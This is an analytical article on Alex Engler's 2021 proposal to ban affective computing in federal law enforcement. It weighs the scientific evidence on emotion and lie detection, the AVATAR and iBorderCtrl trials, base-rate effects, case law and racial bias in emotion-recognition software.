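# Alex Engler's 2021 call to ban affective computing in federal law enforcement

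## What Engler proposed in 2021

On 4 August 2021 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Why President Biden should ban affective computing in federal law enforcement*, a short commentary by Alex Engler, then a fellow in its Governance Studies programme. Affective computing is the use of data and algorithms to recognise or influence human emotion and state of mind. Law enforcement agencies have experimented with it, and some companies say their products can tell from a person's face, body or voice whether they are lying or intend to commit a crime. Engler asked President Joe Biden to ban federal law enforcement agencies from using affective computing. He proposed doing so by executive order, a presidential directive that binds federal agencies without a new law but can be revoked by a later president.

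Engler had practised and taught data science for about ten years before he turned to the subject. He later worked in the White House, first as Assistant Director of AI Policy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and then as Director for Democracy and Technology at the National Security Council, according to *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025), a page from his next employer, the University of Pennsylvania.

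### Four tasks under one name

The term "affective computing" predates police interest in the technology. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined it in 1995 as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion", as Picard (2010) recalls in *Affective Computing*. Her opening example there is a wristband that records skin conductance, a measure of arousal. A young autistic woman wore it, saw that pacing calmed her, and showed the data to a friend who had been telling her to stop. She chose to take the measurement and decided who saw it, whereas a traveller at a border interview would have far less control over either.

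Engler's working definition of affective computing covers algorithms that analyse bodies, faces and voices to infer emotion and state of mind. Including "state of mind" matters because lying and planning a robbery are not emotions. A ban limited to inferring emotion would miss the uses that worry him most.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, notes in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* that people often use "affective computing", "sentiment analysis" and "emotion recognition" interchangeably. It helps to distinguish four tasks.

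Identifying a person means matching a face, fingerprint or DNA sample to a record to find a name. Facial recognition, as the term is used here, does only this. Emotion recognition labels a face, voice, posture or physiological signal with an emotion such as "anger". Automated deception detection is harder because it needs a signal specific to deceit, and honest people can be frightened while liars can be calm. Predicting criminal intent concerns an act that may never happen.

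Podoletz (2022), in *We have to talk about emotional AI and crime*, draws similar distinctions and gives a practical reason for them. If software reports an assault, an officer or a court can check whether one took place, but a report that somebody has violent intentions is much harder to verify. She also distinguishes the long-established use of body measurements to identify people from attempts, dating back to nineteenth-century criminology, to infer criminal tendencies from the body. She groups emotional AI with those attempts, although it uses passing behaviour rather than fixed traits.

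### Where the edge of the ban falls

Engler writes that his ban would not prevent facial recognition, speech-to-text transcription or weapon detection, because affective computing is concerned with "emotional and personality analysis". The ban therefore depends on what the software infers, and the same camera and footage can be used for both permitted and banned analysis. In one of his examples, a county police force in the UK was experimenting with a system whose makers say it identifies "anger and distress" as well as performing facial recognition. A federal agency that bought such a product could presumably keep using the facial recognition but would have to switch off the emotion analysis.

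The table applies his test to ten cases. He settles the first six, directly or by clear implication. The other four are extrapolations from his wording.

| Use by a federal law enforcement agency | What the agency learns | Position under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a face to a database | Who the person is | Outside the ban |
| Transcribing a recorded interview | Which words the person spoke | Outside the ban |
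| Finding a gun in camera footage | Whether an object is a weapon | Outside the ban |
| Scanning faces for anger | An emotion | Inside the ban |
| Scoring a traveller's answers for deceit | Whether the person is lying | Inside the ban |
| Flagging a passer-by as a likely offender | Criminal intent | Inside the ban |
| Monitoring an officer's own fatigue at the wheel | Drowsiness | Inside on a literal reading |
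| Detecting a fight in progress | Whether an act is taking place | Probably outside |
| Rating the mood of social media posts | Emotion or opinion in text | Unclear |
| Running a polygraph that an examiner reads | Signs that the examiner takes for deceit | Probably outside |

Engler lists driver monitoring among the affective technologies that deserve more research, since it might warn exhausted drivers and reduce traffic deaths, along with audio analysis that might identify veterans at risk of suicide. His ban would not affect these uses in a private car or a veterans' hospital. But an order against "affective computing in federal law enforcement" would, read literally, also stop a border agency from putting fatigue monitors in its own trucks or offering the suicide screening to its own staff. His reasoning doesn't support that result, because nobody would be treating an officer's fatigue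 as evidence of a crime. A drafter could solve the problem by banning the use of these tools only on suspects, witnesses, travellers and the public.

Fights raise a different difficulty, because software that reports a punch identifies an event, while software that reports "aggression" before any punch infers a state of mind. Podoletz expects developers to move towards the second kind. She describes a proposed drone system that estimates people's poses from the air and picks out those that look violent. She also doubts that current tools could tell a violent crime from martial arts training.

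Engler's definition of affective computing covers bodies, faces and voices, but not text. He also describes it more broadly, as technologies that use data and algorithms to recognise and influence emotions, which would include text. Podoletz reports that British police were already using sentiment analysis, which extracts opinions and feelings from written language, to follow trends on social media in the early 2010s.

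Engler's ban applies to software and does not cover people who make the same judgements themselves. He does not mention the polygraph, which records heart activity, breathing and the electrical activity of the skin. Software that scores a polygraph chart would count as an algorithm, but a human examiner who reads one does not. The ban also leaves out officers who watch travellers for suspicious behaviour, as Transportation Security Administration officers have done at US airports. If it is wrong for software to treat a nervous face as evidence of guilt, it is hard to see why it is acceptable for an officer to do so unaided.

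### The argument in four premises

Engler wrote in running prose. Broken into steps, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Affective computing does not work reliably enough for the high stakes of law enforcement.
2. Its use by police rests on the idea that an expression, a physical reaction or a tone of voice can be evidence of wrongdoing, and a country committed to civil liberty should reject that idea.
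3. Without a ban, some agencies may overestimate the technology and adopt it anyway.
4. The president can prevent this by executive order, quickly and at little cost.

He then adds an exception: if independent research demonstrates the validity and efficacy of a specific affective technology, the government could exempt it.

Engler leaves open whether affective computing works reliably for driver monitoring or automated therapy, but calls lie detection and the detection of criminal behaviour "clearly beyond the capacity of affective computing". His main evidence is a Canadian border agency's evaluation of AVATAR, an automated interviewing system, which found that the system could not reliably identify deceit. He also cites psychologists' doubts about bodily signs of lying, a review of research on facial expressions, and journalists' tests showing that glasses or a bookshelf in the background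 could distort the results of commercial interviewing software.

The civil liberties premise would stand even if the software were accurate, which makes the exception puzzling. Good validation studies would address the complaint that a tool does not work, but not the complaint that the state has no business treating a tone of voice as a sign of guilt. Engler does not say which concern should prevail if they lead to different conclusions. He grants the exception so readily that reliability seems to be his main concern, though he uses stronger language about civil liberties, saying the practice would be "prototypically dystopian" were it not already in use in China.

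Most of Engler's evidence that federal law enforcement may adopt affective computing comes from elsewhere. He cites a report in *The Guardian* that dozens of local US police departments use EyeDetect, a product that its makers say detects deception from eye movements. He also mentions the British county force and iBorderCtrl, a research project that attempted lie detection at borders and on which the EU spent around five million euros. His federal example is the Department of Homeland Security, which helped fund and test AVATAR but seems to have decided against using it. He concedes that federal law enforcement had largely refrained from using the technology.

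So the prediction rests on analogy and on supply. The analogy is with facial recognition, which federal agencies took up before most of them kept track of its use, as a government audit had found the month before. On supply, Engler notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sold cloud services that they said could detect some emotion in facial images, that IBM sold a tone analyser, and that a buyer had just paid $74.5 million for the emotion-detection company Affectiva. Cameras that agencies install for facial recognition can feed emotion software too. (Brookings discloses that Microsoft supports the initiative that published the piece and that Amazon, Google and IBM support the institution generally. Any pull from that money would have been against his conclusion.)

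This all makes federal adoption plausible, but a federal ban would leave the US users Engler can name, local police departments with EyeDetect, free to continue. He expects the ban to "send a signal" to state and local forces that the evidence does not justify the technology, but offers no example of local police giving up a tool because of such a signal. He also hopes a ban would deter companies from following the path of Clearview AI, a notorious facial recognition vendor, and show other countries that the United States stands for safe and ethical AI. Those benefits are possible but hard to measure. The most certain benefit, though also the narrowest, is that federal officers would not use an unproven tool.

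If federal law enforcement agencies barely use affective computing, they would lose little by giving it up. The ban is also narrow, so research and commercial uses could continue. Engler admits that the US rarely bans a technology before its harm is widely demonstrated, but he thinks this case is clear enough to justify a ban.

The exception is the least developed part of the proposal. It applies to specific technologies rather than the whole field, so a success in fatigue detection would not permit the use of a lie detector. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the tool. But Engler names no body to judge the research, sets no acceptable error rate, and does not say whether laboratory results would be enough or the tool would also have to work at a real checkpoint. An agency that wanted to buy a tool could therefore interpret "independent research demonstrates validity"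 loosely.

### Why he rejected wider bans

Engler considered two broader versions of the ban. One would have prohibited affective computing in high-stakes decisions generally, including hiring and college admissions. He does not object to this in principle, but says it would need action by Congress, which would take time.

The other option was a ban covering all federal agencies, which a president could order alone. Engler objected that it might block valuable uses. His example of screening veterans for suicide risk is relevant because a federal department runs veterans' health care, although he does not make that connection himself. Excluding both options leaves federal law enforcement, where he thinks mistakes matter most and where the president can act alone.

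### Earlier calls and the response

The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, had asked for limits before Engler did. In December 2018, its *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) called for "stringent regulation" of what it termed affect recognition and listed policing among the uses that created "deeply concerning risks". A year later, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) opened its recommendations with a call to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives, and asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. The examples in that recommendation were job interviews, insurance prices, assessments of patients' pain and student performance.

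This is close to the wider ban that Engler set aside as too slow. AI Now classed affect recognition as a subclass of facial recognition and also wanted to halt the use of facial recognition in policing and other sensitive areas until governments had studied the risks and regulated it. Engler separates the two. He says facial recognition "does work", despite its limitations, and doesn't include it in his proposed ban.

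On 16 February 2021, more than 40 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to Biden asking for an executive order, the same kind of instrument Engler would propose six months later (ACLU, 2021). They wanted the order to halt all federal use of facial recognition "and other forms of biometric technology" for as long as bias pervaded the systems and Congress had not authorised specific uses with safeguards. They also wanted to stop state and local governments from buying facial recognition with federal money. This would have restricted local police as well, which Engler's proposal would not do.

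The signatories did not raise emotion recognition. They mainly feared tracking, and they held that facial recognition would be intolerable in a free society "even if the technology worked perfectly". No validation study could answer that objection, but one could support a case for Engler's exception.

The coalition also backed a moratorium bill in Congress. In June, Reason (2021) reported that the bill would ban real-time federal biometric surveillance, including by voice and gait, unless a statute explicitly authorised it. It would also withhold public safety grants from state and local governments that practised such surveillance. Engler's proposal was much narrower and required only the president's signature.

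Engler's call drew little attention. The trade site Biometric Update ran a short article, *Affective biometrics*, which credited Brookings without naming Engler and mentioned AI Now's earlier call. The article said Brookings wanted a ban on "federal use" of the technology, but Engler had rejected a ban covering all agencies. By contrast, Reuters and the BBC had covered AI Now's demand on 12 December 2019, according to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage. The BBC had mentioned the testing of criminal suspects for signs of deception.

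## Whether emotion or deceit can be read from a face or voice

Engler's premise that affective computing is too unreliable for policing covers several inferences. Software first identifies an expression, such as a scowl, from a camera or microphone recording. It may then infer an emotion from the expression, deceit from the emotion, and guilt from the deceit. A product can do well at one of these steps and fail at the next.

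| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Signal to expression | The software agrees with trained human coders, in the light and noise of a real checkpoint |
| Expression to emotion | People who feel the emotion usually show the expression, and people who show it usually feel the emotion |
| Emotion to deceit | Liars and honest people differ in that emotion when they answer the same question with something at stake |
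| Deceit to guilt | People who lie to an officer are usually hiding an offence |

Some products judge whether a person is lying from eye movements or voice, without first inferring emotion. Research on whether scowls mean anger doesn't settle whether those products work, although Engler cites evidence on both emotion recognition and lie detection to support the same conclusion.

The dispute is mostly about what facial movements mean. Recording them is probably the easiest part. The Facial Action Coding System, a standard scheme in psychology, lists the visible movements of the facial muscles, and software can label many of them from video.

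### From an expression to an emotion

In *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on facial movement and emotion. They concluded that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, explains there that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A detector that treated every scowl as anger would therefore miss about three-quarters of the anger and mislabel some people who were concentrating.

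In a separate article in the same journal, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two other psychologists argued that facial expressions carry meaning even though they do not match six basic emotions one to one, and that researchers should also measure the voice, head and body. Both groups reject the rule that a scowl means anger, but they disagree about how much a richer measurement could reveal about a person's emotions.

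In a later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos and asked the viewers what they had felt. They tried to predict the average viewer's feelings about a video from the faces. Using one person's face, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, so the predictions explained roughly 7% and 2% of the variation. When they averaged the faces of everyone who had watched the video, the correlations rose to 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

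A film studio could average over a test audience in this way, but a border officer has only one face to look at. The single-face figures measure how well one person's face predicts what other people felt, so they are low partly because viewers felt different things. On the other hand, the researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, while a traveller with something to hide would avoid showing emotion.

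*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* supports Barrett. It examined photographs of actors portraying 13 emotions and found moderately reliable and specific facial patterns for only fear, happiness and surprise. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* supports Cowen, reporting that 21 of 28 dimensions of expression had very similar meanings across cultures. But that result concerns how observers interpret faces, and observers in different cultures can agree that someone looks frightened when he isn't.

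The same gap affects the benchmarks for newer AI models. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, finds that general models that handle text, images and sound perform worse than specialised ones unless developers tune them for emotion. It reports how well one tuned model, Emotion-LLaMA, matched the labels that human viewers had given to film clips, choosing from seven emotions. Even a perfect score would only show that the model agreed with the viewers. After training on that collection, the model matched the label for 93% of happy clips, 44% of fearful ones and 3% of disgusted ones, with an average of 64% across the seven emotions. Fear is presumably the emotion that a border agency would care about most.

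Voices pose a further problem because the words spoken can also convey emotion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) points out that collections of emotional speech differ in how clearly the words alone reveal the emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this. A model that scores well on sentences like "I'm so angry with you" may have learned little about tone.

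### From emotion to deceit

People are poor at spotting lies. Psychologists have suggested that observers may look for the wrong cues, or that liars may give off few usable ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, using four meta-analyses, one of which drew on 153 samples and 66 behavioural cues. They concluded that people fail mainly because the cues are faint.

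A camera that captures 30 frames a second should detect lies better than people do if human eyes are too slow, but it will have little more to find if liars and honest people barely differ. Suen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, take the hopeful view that reliable signs exist but are too small and brief for people to catch. They cite a meta-analysis in which people correctly judged 61% of truthful messages and 47% of deceptive ones, an average of 54%, which makers of lie detectors often quote.

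The makers have some support from laboratory experiments, which have found that pupils widen more when people make false statements or read statements about a mock crime they have committed. The police product EyeDetect relies on such effects. The person answers true-or-false questions on a screen while a camera tracks the eyes, and the software looks for signs of the extra mental effort that lying is supposed to take. Converus, the manufacturer, has advertised accuracy of about 86% and presents automatic scoring as an advantage over the polygraph because no examiner's opinion affects the result. However, pupils also widen when people see a familiar face or their own name and try to hide that they recognize it, so the response isn't specific to lying.

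Voice stress analysis, which looks for signs of strain in speech, did badly in a field test funded by the US National Institute of Justice. Researchers asked arrestees in an Oklahoma jail about recent drug use, ran two commercial voice stress programs on their answers, and checked the answers against urine tests. The programs detected about 15% of the lies. Arrestees also seemed to lie less when they believed a machine was checking them, so police might find such a tool useful even if it did not work, as long as people believed it did.

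### The AVATAR kiosk

Engler's scientific case centres on AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time), a kiosk that researchers at the University of Arizona developed. An animated face on the kiosk questions travellers while sensors record their eyes, voice and movements.

The US field tests took place in Nogales, Arizona, between December 2011 and August 2012. As Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues describe in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, the kiosk interviewed 258 volunteers who were applying for faster border crossing and had already passed background checks. It used only the voice, and it compared each answer with the person's own baseline so that general nervousness would not count against anyone. (A baseline cannot remove the jolt that an honest person may feel at one particular question, such as whether they have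 ever used illegal drugs.)

Nobody established which applicants had lied, so the tests could not measure the kiosk's accuracy. The team had six weeks to prepare and aimed only to learn whether the kiosk could run an interview. In the second test, the kiosk rated 35% of answers as medium risk and 4% as high risk. Unless these pre-screened applicants were hiding something in more than a third of their answers, most of the flags were false alarms. Observers noted that in one interview it marked 16 of 21 answers as suspicious. In the first test, the kiosk had often registered "yes" as "no", and some officers did not know that a tablet application showed the flags.

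Canada ran the experiment that Engler relies on. In San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018), the developers describe a mock customs interview with 82 volunteers, half of whom carried a package of pretend drugs. The kiosk asked 17 questions while the corners of the screen showed icons for guns, other weapons, explosives and drugs. Eye tracking worked best, because the pretend smugglers tended to avoid looking at the drug icon. A real smuggler who knew this could presumably look at the icon to avoid detection.

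The official account is Gorodnichy (2018), *Design and evaluation of biometric-enabled interview assisting traveller screening technology*. Its abstract describes a mock-up experiment with the kiosk at the Canada Border Services Agency, in partnership with the two universities, and this is almost certainly the same experiment. Hilary Beaumont, in the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*, also reports that the agency's test had 82 volunteers, split evenly. Pixel Envy's *Unproven Biometrics Are Increasingly Being Used at Border Crossings* reproduces the passage. Beaumont dates the test to March 2016, while the university's article puts it in 2017 at an Ottawa airport.

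Beaumont reports the result without giving percentages. AVATAR was "better than a random guess" and better than people at detecting the liars, but the report warned that the results might not carry over to the real world and recommended further testing. Engler wrote that the system "performed dismally". Both descriptions could fit the same score, since a detector that was right 60% of the time would beat chance and still be useless at a border.

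Engler's more technical complaint was that the evaluators had built and tested the model on the same data. A model can learn coincidences in its data, for instance that several of the pretend smugglers happened to blink slowly. Testing it on the same people then inflates its measured accuracy.

This is a serious worry with the Canadian data because the sensors took more than a million measurements of each person, but there were only 82 people. If a million yes-or-no signals were all random coin tosses, about 16 of them would match the true label for at least 60 of the 82 volunteers, a score of 73% or more. A developer who picked one of those signals would seem to have a decent lie detector, but its accuracy would fall to about 50% on the next 82 people. The kiosk's measurements were not independent coin tosses, so this example isn't an estimate of its error, but it shows why a model needs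 to be tested on people whose data wasn't used to train it.

The developers' accuracy claims have moved around a good deal:

- In Security Today (2011), Douglas Derrick, one of the developers, claimed about 89% in laboratory studies. He also described a test in Warsaw in which the kiosk caught every border guard carrying a mock bomb, along with "some false positives".
- After the Canadian experiment, Aaron Elkins, another developer, gave a range of 60% to 75% and sometimes up to 80%, according to the security news site iHLS.
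- Discern Science International, the company founded to sell the kiosk, claimed 80% to 85% in the Financial Times' *AI lie detector developed for airport security* and 70% to 92% in Verdict.

Part of the spread may be genuine. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, argued from an experiment with European border guards that deception detection works when researchers build a model for one specific context. If so, a good score for spotting false documents is weak evidence that a system can detect drug smuggling, and an agency would have to validate each use separately.

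Neither government deployed the kiosk. The Canadian agency told the Financial Times that it had not made field testing a priority because of "significant limitations" of the experiment and the technology. Homeland Security found the kiosk too slow for operational use, according to Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*. The American finding supports Engler's position less than it seems to, because a faster kiosk would resolve that objection without being any better at detecting lies.

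### iBorderCtrl and newer lie detectors

The EU's iBorderCtrl project also put travellers in front of a virtual border guard. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) reports that the project's software used 38 features, including left-eye blinks and increases in facial redness, and that the project ran pilots at Hungarian, Greek and Latvian land borders. The published accuracy figures come from a much smaller test. According to Suen and colleagues, the developers trained and tested the system on 32 volunteers and reported that it correctly classified 73.66% of deceptive and 75.55% of honest interviewees. A score of 75% from a sample that size has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, which is too wide to justify reporting decimals.

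A journalist from The Intercept later tried the system and answered every question honestly. The Financial Times reported that the system judged a quarter of the answers to be lies. That is close to what one would expect from the developers' own figure for honest people, though the newspaper called it a failure.

iBorderCtrl also shows how easily deceit turns into guilt. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) criticises the project for treating deception as a valid predictor of guilt and risk. Travellers may lie because they are embarrassed about a relationship or afraid of being sent back to a dangerous country, while a smuggler may get through by answering every question truthfully if nobody asks the right one. An accurate lie detector would still need evidence that the lies it found were about crimes.

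The most impressive recent result comes from Suen and colleagues, who trained neural networks on videos of job interviews with 121 applicants to a Taiwanese company. After the interviews, the applicants reported in a confidential questionnaire how much they had promoted themselves honestly and how much they had embellished. Using facial and head movements, the models explained 91% of the variance in honest self-promotion and defence and 84% of the variance in the deceptive kind. Their estimates also matched the applicants' answers more closely than those of 30 human resources professionals did.

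These figures are surprisingly high. Explaining 84% of the variance means a correlation of about 0.92, which would be good even between one person's answers to the same questionnaire on two occasions. Each 15-minute video contains about 27,000 frames, so the models had a huge amount of data from very few people, which creates the same risk of learning chance patterns as with AVATAR. The models also predicted how much embellishment a person admitted to overall, not whether a given answer was false. Repeating the study with applicants to a different employer would be much more informative than a higher score on these applicants.

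### What 80% accuracy means at a border

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for both liars and honest people, and 100 of 10,000 travellers lie. It flags 80 of the liars and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest travellers. About 4% of the 2,060 people it flags are lying.

If *b* is the base rate (the share of travellers who lie), *s* the share of liars the system catches and *h* the share of honest people it clears, then the share of flagged people who are lying is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*)). The table applies this formula to the same 10,000 travellers, using the human and iBorderCtrl rates given above.

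| Who or what judges | Liars flagged (of 100) | Honest people flagged (of 9,900) | Share of those flagged who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaided person | 47 | 3,861 | 1.2% |
| iBorderCtrl at its reported rates | 74 | 2,421 | 3.0% |
| A system that is right 80% of the time | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| A system that is right 99% of the time | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The makers can reasonably reply that a flag only sends the traveller to a human officer for more questions. About 21 of 2,060 travellers picked at random would be liars, compared with 80 of the 2,060 flagged by the 80% system. That is a real improvement in deciding whom to question. But a flag is very weak evidence against any one traveller, and an officer who knows only that the machine flagged someone may not realise this.

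The result also depends heavily on the setting. If half of the people questioned are lying, 80% of those the same system flags are liars. The Warsaw and Canadian experiments both assigned half of their participants to the guilty role, which makes a lie detector look more convincing than it would where few people lie. A detective interviewing a few strong suspects may be closer to those conditions than a border officer is, and the base-rate objection is much weaker there. The objection that the accuracy figure is unproven still applies.

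### Which of Engler's claims hold in 2026

Engler was right that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to what one person feels, and Cowen's data support him almost as well as Barrett's review does. But he went too far in his Brookings commentary when he wrote that there is "no scientific basis" for thinking that body language, facial expressions and vocal pitch indicate deception at all. Research suggests that these cues are weak and change with the situation, which makes them a poor basis for a lie detector but leaves some room for improvement.

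Engler's verdict on lie detection accurately describes what developers have demonstrated for law enforcement, but it is less secure as a prediction. AI models have improved enormously since 2021, and a model might combine faint cues in ways that people cannot. Higher scores on volunteers who are pretending to lie won't show how much information those cues contain. The jail study used a better test, in which researchers asked people a question that mattered to them and checked the answers without relying on how they looked or sounded. To use Engler's exception for validated tools, an agency would need a similar test at a working checkpoint, including a count of false positives.

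## The civil liberties case and the case for acting early

In his Brookings commentary, Engler objects on civil liberties grounds to the presumption behind police use of affective computing, which is that a person's face, body or voice can reveal a crime. He could mean that the presumption is false, in which case his civil liberties premise mostly repeats the one about reliability. Or he could mean that police should not act on such signals even when they are accurate.

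### If the detector were almost always right

If a detector made only one mistake in a million readings, a tone of voice would be evidence in the ordinary sense, and nobody could call the presumption false. Whether any objection remained would depend on what the detector detected.

Anger and fear are lawful. An accurate emotion detector would reveal to officers the feelings of people who had done nothing wrong, and anyone who knew about it would have reason to compose their face near a police camera. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed police to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a lawfully stopped car because the sniff revealed only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. That reasoning doesn't answer the objection to detecting anger, because people have a right to be angry.

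The civil liberties case against detecting deceit is harder to make, because knowingly telling a federal officer a material lie is itself a crime. An accurate lie detector would therefore expose an offence, much as the dog does. Compulsion is still a worry, since a traveller can decline to answer a question but cannot stop their pupils from widening. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court suggested, without deciding the point, that a compulsory lie detector test might violate the right against self-incrimination even though it measures the body.

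An accurate detector of criminal intent would flag people for plans they might still abandon. Punishing them for those plans would be wrong, but most people would accept a brief stop if it prevented a bombing.

So part of the objection survives perfect accuracy. There are at least three ways to reconcile it with Engler's exception for validated tools:

- **Drop the principle.** If Engler objects only to false presumptions, the exception makes sense, but civil liberties then add little to his argument about reliability.
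- **Narrow the exception.** It could cover only uses in which nobody treats the reading as a sign of guilt, such as fatigue alarms for officers. A validated lie detector would stay banned.
- **Make validation necessary but not sufficient.** Once a tool had passed its tests, the president or Congress would still have to decide whether to allow it, and might require consent or a warrant.

The last fits his text best because he writes that an exception "could easily be made", not that it must be. The word "easily" does suggest he expected little argument at that stage.

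### What courts already allow

US law already lets police treat some expressive behaviour as evidence. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had been standing with an opaque bag in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. He ran when he saw a convoy of police cars. Officers caught him, patted him down and found a handgun.

Five of the nine justices upheld the stop. They wrote that "nervous, evasive behavior" is a pertinent factor in reasonable suspicion, the standard an officer must meet to stop someone briefly. They also accepted that officers would sometimes stop innocent people.

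The decision doesn't make a nervous face enough to justify a stop. The majority relied on the man's flight and the location together, and repeated that neither being in such an area nor refusing to cooperate is enough on its own. All nine justices declined to rule that running from the police always justifies a stop. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four who thought this stop unjustified, listed innocent reasons to run, such as catching a bus or avoiding someone boring.

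The majority's reasoning is weaker when applied to software. The justices relied on common sense because courts had no empirical studies of suspicious behaviour, and they said they could not demand scientific certainty "where none exists". But the maker of a commercial detector can measure how often it is wrong, and an agency can refuse to buy the detector until someone has measured this.

An officer must also be able to justify a stop to a judge. A judge can assess "He saw us and ran", but can learn little from a deception score of 0.8 without knowing how often such scores are right. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's record in training or certification can be enough reason to trust its alert. Judges might treat a validated detector the same way, which would favour Engler's exception over his principle.

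A camera can also score everyone who walks past, even on movements they cannot control, while an officer can study only a few people at a time. As the border example above showed, even a fairly accurate system can flag far more honest people than liars. The justices in *Wardlow* accepted some mistaken stops, but they were not considering a method that would produce so many.

*Wardlow* gives travellers little protection at the border itself, where officers may question people and search their luggage without suspicion. A traveller flagged by a machine would therefore struggle to challenge the flag in court, which is a good reason to settle the matter through policy, as Engler proposed.

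Seven members of Congress also warned, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), that prosecutors might bring more serious charges because software had inferred a suspect's state of mind. Many crimes require proof of intent, so such an inference could do much more harm than prompting a few extra questions at a checkpoint.

### Unequal errors

Engler writes that affective computing would be "especially harmful to minorities and people with disabilities". He infers this from the record of AI in general and cites no study of affective computing itself, although direct evidence on race already existed.

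For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), information systems researcher Lauren Rhue ran portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players were all men of similar age and build, wore similar clothes and looked at the camera. Rhue reports in an article for The Conversation that, across 400 portraits, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's product rated them as three times as contemptuous.

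She compares Darren Collison, a Black player, with Gordon Hayward, a white player. Both were smiling, and Face++ gave them almost identical smile scores, but it rated Collison's expression as 27% angry and Hayward's as 0.13% angry. An officer who questioned everyone with an anger score above 25% would have questioned Collison but not Hayward.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier however much they smiled, whereas the gap in Microsoft's scores appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as smiles widened. Microsoft's pattern would still matter at a checkpoint, where few people smile broadly. The study is limited because its smile scores also came from software, whose errors could distort the comparison, and because portraits of male athletes are a narrow sample.

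Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, covered more groups. They ran two leading academic models on a large collection of photographs that annotators had labelled by apparent race. They then took 2,650 results, chosen to balance race and predicted emotion, and checked which people were smiling or had a neutral face. The table covers the people whom the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. The last column is the sum of the other two columns.

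| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

The gap in smiling between white and Latino people was not statistically significant, but the gaps in neutral faces were significant for every group. Neutral faces probably matter more to police, because most people in a queue have a neutral expression.

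These figures measure how many of the negative labels look wrong, not how likely a model is to misread a smiling Black person. If the collection contained fewer photographs of Black people frowning, a larger share of the negative labels given to Black people would be wrong even if the models treated everyone alike. The audit is therefore good evidence that an officer should trust a "negative" label less when the person isn't white, but weaker evidence about how often innocent people in each group would be flagged.

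Khan and Stinson also sampled photographs from two collections that developers use to train such models. Only 4% showed people with the darkest skin tones, which may explain some of the bias. About 41% were posed, although both collections were supposed to show natural expressions.

For disabled people, the case depends more on inference, but the inference is strong. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, a stroke can paralyse half of it, and many autistic people avoid eye contact. AVATAR's developers got their best results by tracking where people looked. Software trained mostly on people without these conditions could easily score people who have them as hostile or evasive. Officers make the same mistake, but people can explain their condition to an officer.

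### The precedent of facial recognition

Engler's case for acting early draws on what happened with facial recognition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), found that 20 of them owned or used the technology. Fourteen used outside systems, such as those of companies or state police, to support criminal investigations, and 13 of those 14 did not know which ones their staff were using.

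The auditors relied on what agencies reported about themselves, and some of the answers seem to have been wrong. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*, five agencies denied using Clearview AI, whose software searches about three billion photographs taken from websites and social media. Clearview's internal data listed users at all five, including criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service who had run between 101 and 500 searches. The company gave free trials to individual employees, so staff could start using the software without their managers' knowledge.

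Oversight came slowly. GAO later reported that six agencies had run about 60,000 searches before they required any training. By March 2026, agencies had carried out 17 of the 26 recommendations from the 2021 audit. Four others no longer applied because the agencies had stopped using outside systems or had no plans to use them. Five remained open, including all four addressed to the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms bureau.

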